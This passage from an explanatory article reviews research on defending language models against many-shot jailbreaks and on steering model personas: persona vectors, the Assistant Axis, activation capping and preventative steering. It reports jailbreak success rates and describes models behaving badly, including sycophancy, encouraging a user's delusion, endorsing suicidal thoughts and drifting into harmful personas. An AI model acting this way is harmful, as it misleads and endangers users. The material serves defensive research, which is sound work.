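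Without further training, marking the tokens weakened the attack but also made the correct responses less probable. Panickssery and Ackerman therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 2,000 examples with the marks, and trained a comparison model on the same examples without them. Both versions of the marking did more than fine-tuning alone to reduce the benefit an attacker gets from adding examples, and the stronger version worked better.

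But the marked model became worse than the comparison model at continuing number sequences from examples in the prompt. Panickssery and Ackerman suggested introducing the marks at the start of post-training, so that the model has longer to learn what they mean.

Later work did not find the same advantage over fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering with the self-recognition vector and with two new vectors for the user and assistant roles. Every setting was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use of the prompt. They then fine-tuned models with several kinds of role marking, but could not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Better training data made fine-tuning alone a stronger baseline, but that doesn't fully explain the change, because marking had failed to beat fine-tuning even before they improved the data.

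They also taught a model to read the marks with tasks such as outputting only the tokens marked as the assistant's. It learned this perfectly, but the skill didn't transfer to refusing many-shot attacks.

Another group had more success with a related idea. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 paper on how models tell system text from user text, found that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts such as how close a token is to the start of the prompt. Changing the tokens' position numbers helped the models separate the roles. The paper doesn't settle whether marking would stop many-shot jailbreaks, which depend on confusion between the user and the assistant.

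### Fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks

The two defenses that worked in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* were simpler. One was input sanitization, in which the company running the model strips official role tags from the user's input. The other was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of harmless conversations, number sequences, and attacks followed by proper responses.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three sets of harmful questions and one set of attacks meant to make the model insult the user. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's response appropriate under the longest attacks they tried.

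| Attack | No defense | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning worked on all four datasets, while sanitization was enough for harmful questions but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery call the combination of the two the most effective defense, and it made the bad responses least probable in three of the four datasets. But the combination barely improved the responses the model actually gave, because fine-tuning alone had already fixed nearly all of them. They suspect that sanitization did so well partly because the model is weak, and expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage in larger models.

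Fine-tuning also reduced or eliminated the benefit to the attacker of adding more examples. Anil and colleagues had found that the attack still worked after training but needed a longer prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to including attacks on sanitized systems in the training data. But they only tested attacks of up to 8,192 tokens, while Llama 3.1 can read about 128,000. For one set of harmful questions, they estimated that jailbreaks would start working again at about 32,000 tokens.

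The defense did little harm to the model's ordinary performance. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned from examples in its prompt just as well. It averaged 7.73 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original model, a difference small enough to be chance.

The fine-tuned model's style in long, friendly conversations did suffer. When Claude compared the two models' replies in everyday chats, it preferred the original's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. But its refusals were better suited to the request, and in one set of conversations Claude preferred them 67% of the time, against 15% for the original's. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix the style, but they did not test this.

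## Can a persona be steered, and is steering better than training?

Researchers can change a model's persona by steering, and one light form of steering has prevented many harmful answers without measurably reducing the model's abilities. Fine-tuning did better than steering at giving a model a new character in a direct comparison on small models. The persona research described here comes from mentors and groups outside Panickssery's stream. It addresses questions the stream's profile also raised, such as how to control a deployed model and why models drift in long conversations.

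### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the basic tool in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Arditi is a former SPAR mentee of Panickssery's, and the paper's last author is Jack Lindsey of Anthropic.

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. CAA needs hundreds of questions with ready-made answers, but Chen and colleagues start from a plain-language description of the trait and have AI models write the rest.

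For an empathy vector, an AI model writes pairs of system prompts, one telling the target model to show empathy and the other telling it to do the opposite. The target model answers the same questions under both prompts. Another AI model scores the empathy in each response, and the experimenter discards responses that don't fit their prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) built an empathy vector for a small Llama model using five pairs of prompts and 400 responses. It kept responses to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the opposite prompts that scored below 50.

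The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write it as:

*v* = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ⁺ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ⁻ *h*(*x*)

*D*⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, and *D*⁻ is the set of responses that don't. Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are sums over these sets, and *h*(*x*) is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of response *x*. CAA instead records activations at a single answer letter. The responses used to compute persona vectors are therefore closer to ordinary chatbot use, but the pairs are less closely matched, since two full responses differ in many ways besides the trait.

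Like other steering vectors, a persona vector can be used to monitor a model as well as steer it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed that measurements along persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. Persona vectors could in principle also be used to screen training data. If the responses in a dataset lie much further along the sycophancy vector than the model's usual responses do, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic.

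Steering works much better on some traits than others. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, compared with 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others were already strong without steering, so there was little room to increase them. The largest gains were for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. For "evil", gpt-oss refused to write the examples that the method needs. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked on the original, although the original's written reasoning still contained some refusals.

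### The Assistant Axis

A vector for one trait doesn't show what a model's usual character is or how it relates to other characters. To find out, Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles, from editor to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers kept the responses in which a judge found enough role-playing, then averaged the activations from those responses. They did the same for the Assistant, the model's default character.

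They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction arranged the roles almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at the other. The Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction but nearer the middle of the others. Characters in these models apparently differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

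Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when it responds as the Assistant minus its average activation when it fully plays other roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to treat a role as their identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

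The axis is also relevant to Panickssery's question about what post-training changes. When Lu and colleagues used the axis from two chat models to steer the corresponding base models, the base models more often described themselves as having helpful human jobs, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly out of characters that the base model had already learned.

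To study drift, the researchers ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. Coding and writing conversations kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one turn to the next. So the models were responding mainly to the latest message, though that message also depended on the earlier conversation.

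Drift can affect safety. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to the Assistant very rarely did so. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

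The finding that coding keeps models in character may not hold for longer tasks. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models from 10 organizations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single anchoring prompt largely restored the Assistant's manner, so developers may sometimes be able to correct drift without changing activations.

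### Activation capping

Steering every response toward the Assistant reduces harmful answers but risks making the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a limit on the axis:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the limit, which is a minimum despite the name "capping". Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *τ* = 4. If *h* = (6, 3), then *h*·*v* is 6, which is above the minimum, so *h* doesn't change. If *h* = (1, 3), then *h*·*v* is 1, so capping changes *h* to (4, 3).

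Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama. They set the limit at about the Assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character, such as an extremist or a criminal. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary of the research gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Even with the larger reduction, about a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work. The researchers chose the layers and the limit that did best on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

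They then replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had awakened the model's consciousness. Without capping, Qwen encouraged the delusion even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, it hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another conversation, capping stopped Llama from endorsing a user's suicidal thoughts. None of the models were frontier models, and none used step-by-step reasoning in these tests.

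### Ready-made personas against sycophancy

Lu and colleagues released their role vectors, which let other researchers compare them with CAA. Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Devil's Advocate* whether adding the vector for a critical role, such as Skeptic, could reduce sycophancy as effectively as subtracting a CAA vector built for the purpose. The CAA vector came from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, whereas the role vectors used no sycophancy data.

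The test had 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user about 60% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%. The table shows how steering changed the share of sycophantic answers, in percentage points, and the sycophancy score, which is the log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the other answer.

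| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, answers | Qwen, score | Qwen, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues report that, based on the scores, the three roles averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. But on Gemma, the roles lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 9.2 points, slightly more than CAA's 8.9. On Qwen, they lowered it by 13.0 points, 62% of CAA's 20.9.

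The scores on Qwen are also less reliable because almost any disturbance lowered them. Random vectors at CAA's strength reduced the score by 1.10 on average, more than half of CAA's effect, though they reduced sycophantic answers by only 5.3 points.

The paper at first reported that critical roles, unlike CAA, preserved accuracy when the user was right. Kelkar and colleagues had tested Qwen on 16 factual claims, half of them true. A keyword-based scorer gave Judge 14 correct answers, Skeptic 13, the unsteered model 12 and CAA only 9. But the scorer made mistakes, such as marking CAA's agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When they had an AI model regrade the answers, all four scored 16 out of 16. The apparent advantage over CAA disappeared, although 16 easy questions can't rule out a small difference.

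The role vectors are nearly orthogonal to the CAA vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. On Qwen, the similarity for Skeptic was −0.10, so adding Skeptic subtracted about a tenth as much of the CAA vector as CAA steering did, but it lowered the sycophancy score almost as far. On Gemma, the similarity was slightly positive, so adding Skeptic moved the activations slightly toward sycophancy as measured by CAA, but sycophancy still fell.

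This suggests that the CAA vector is not the only direction that can reduce sycophancy. The two vectors may still work through the same mechanism, since both could affect the same later computation. Kelkar and colleagues note that even a small shared component could have a large effect.

They also suggested that sycophancy belongs to the persona as a whole, but their other results make this uncertain. Adding agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. For two critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, the setting that reduced sycophancy on Qwen steered the model away from the role. It is therefore hard to predict what a vector will do from the name of its role.

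### Why not train the model instead?

Panickssery has doubts about steering as a practical tool. In a short LessWrong post in late October 2025, Panickssery described an instinct to "slightly cringe at the naiveté of the idea" when reading another steering paper. Panickssery argued that developers already put enormous resources into training, so if they want different behavior, they could improve the data or the reward instead of adjusting activations by hand. Panickssery also alluded to the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human ingenuity.

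Panickssery then offered a reason to continue, which was that some changes may be easiest to express in terms of the concepts a model develops during training. A developer may not know in advance how to describe such a change in a prompt or demonstrate it with examples.

One reader replied with a more familiar answer, that training doesn't always produce the goals developers intended. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) illustrates how steering might help in such cases. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to finance from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model lowered that rate. The steered model scored higher than the original on an honesty test, but its overall alignment recovered only partly.

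Another reader asked whether Panickssery's argument applied to vectors built from contrasting prompts. To make such a vector, a researcher has to describe or demonstrate the behavior in text, and could train the model on that text instead. Panickssery partly conceded the point but suggested the vector might still capture the model's concept better, because it has fewer degrees of freedom. A steering vector makes one fixed change, while fine-tuning can adjust many weights and may fit accidental features of the examples.

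The original CAA experiments only partly support this reply. Steering did better than fine-tuning on open-ended sycophancy, but not on most of the other behaviors.

A third reader pointed out that steering and fine-tuning overlap mathematically. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, learns a small update to the weights. In its simplest version, it adds (*b*·*x*)*a* to a layer's output, where *x* is the input and *a* and *b* are learned vectors. If *b*·*x* is about the same for every input, the update adds nearly the same vector each time, which is what steering does. Steering is then a very restricted kind of fine-tuning, and the question is whether the restriction helps.

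### Fine-tuning a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared steering with training directly. They gave 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Their training starts with about ten first-person statements describing a character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character, and the smaller model being trained answers the same prompts normally. The researchers train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. It then writes reflections on itself and holds conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers train it further on 12,000 of these texts.

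To test how deeply each method had changed the persona, they told the models to stop role-playing and respond naturally, then used a classifier to check whether the persona was still recognizable. Models given their persona in a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning preserved it best on average.

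A judge also found the fine-tuned models' responses more coherent than the steered models' in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. When asked about vaccines, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic answered with capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated words, while the fine-tuned one was sarcastic without either problem.

Training may also reduce drift. The researchers started each conversation with an answer from the original model and asked the fine-tuned model to continue. After the full training, it usually still answered in its new character. It did so less often when trained without the reflections and self-conversations.

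These results favor training, but the comparison has weaknesses. The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the answers used for training, so its scores may have been biased toward its own style. Maiya and colleagues also found the strength of steering hard to tune, and better settings might have produced fewer absurd answers. They report little or no loss of ability except with the malicious persona, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to about 48% with one benign persona and 47% with another.

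The personas were also a favorable case for training, because "sarcastic" and "loving" are easy to describe and demonstrate. Panickssery's argument is about changes that are hard to put into words or data. The Assistant Axis is a better example of such a change, since Lu and colleagues found it by analyzing activations across hundreds of roles. Capping also acts only when the model leaves its usual range, a condition that would be hard to specify with training examples. No one has yet compared capping with training meant to prevent the same drift.

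### Steering during training

Developers can also combine steering with training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses trait vectors to shape the reward a model receives during training. Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model is learning. If the training data contains flattery, the added vector already pushes the model toward it, so training builds less flattery into the weights. The developer removes the vector afterward.

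In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering at the strongest setting lowered the sycophancy score to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% in two Qwen models.

It also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks fell from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. The hallucination rate stayed at 70% or higher in every model. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose slightly, from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes may be noise. A developer who checked only general knowledge and coherence, which hardly changed,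 would have missed the large ones.
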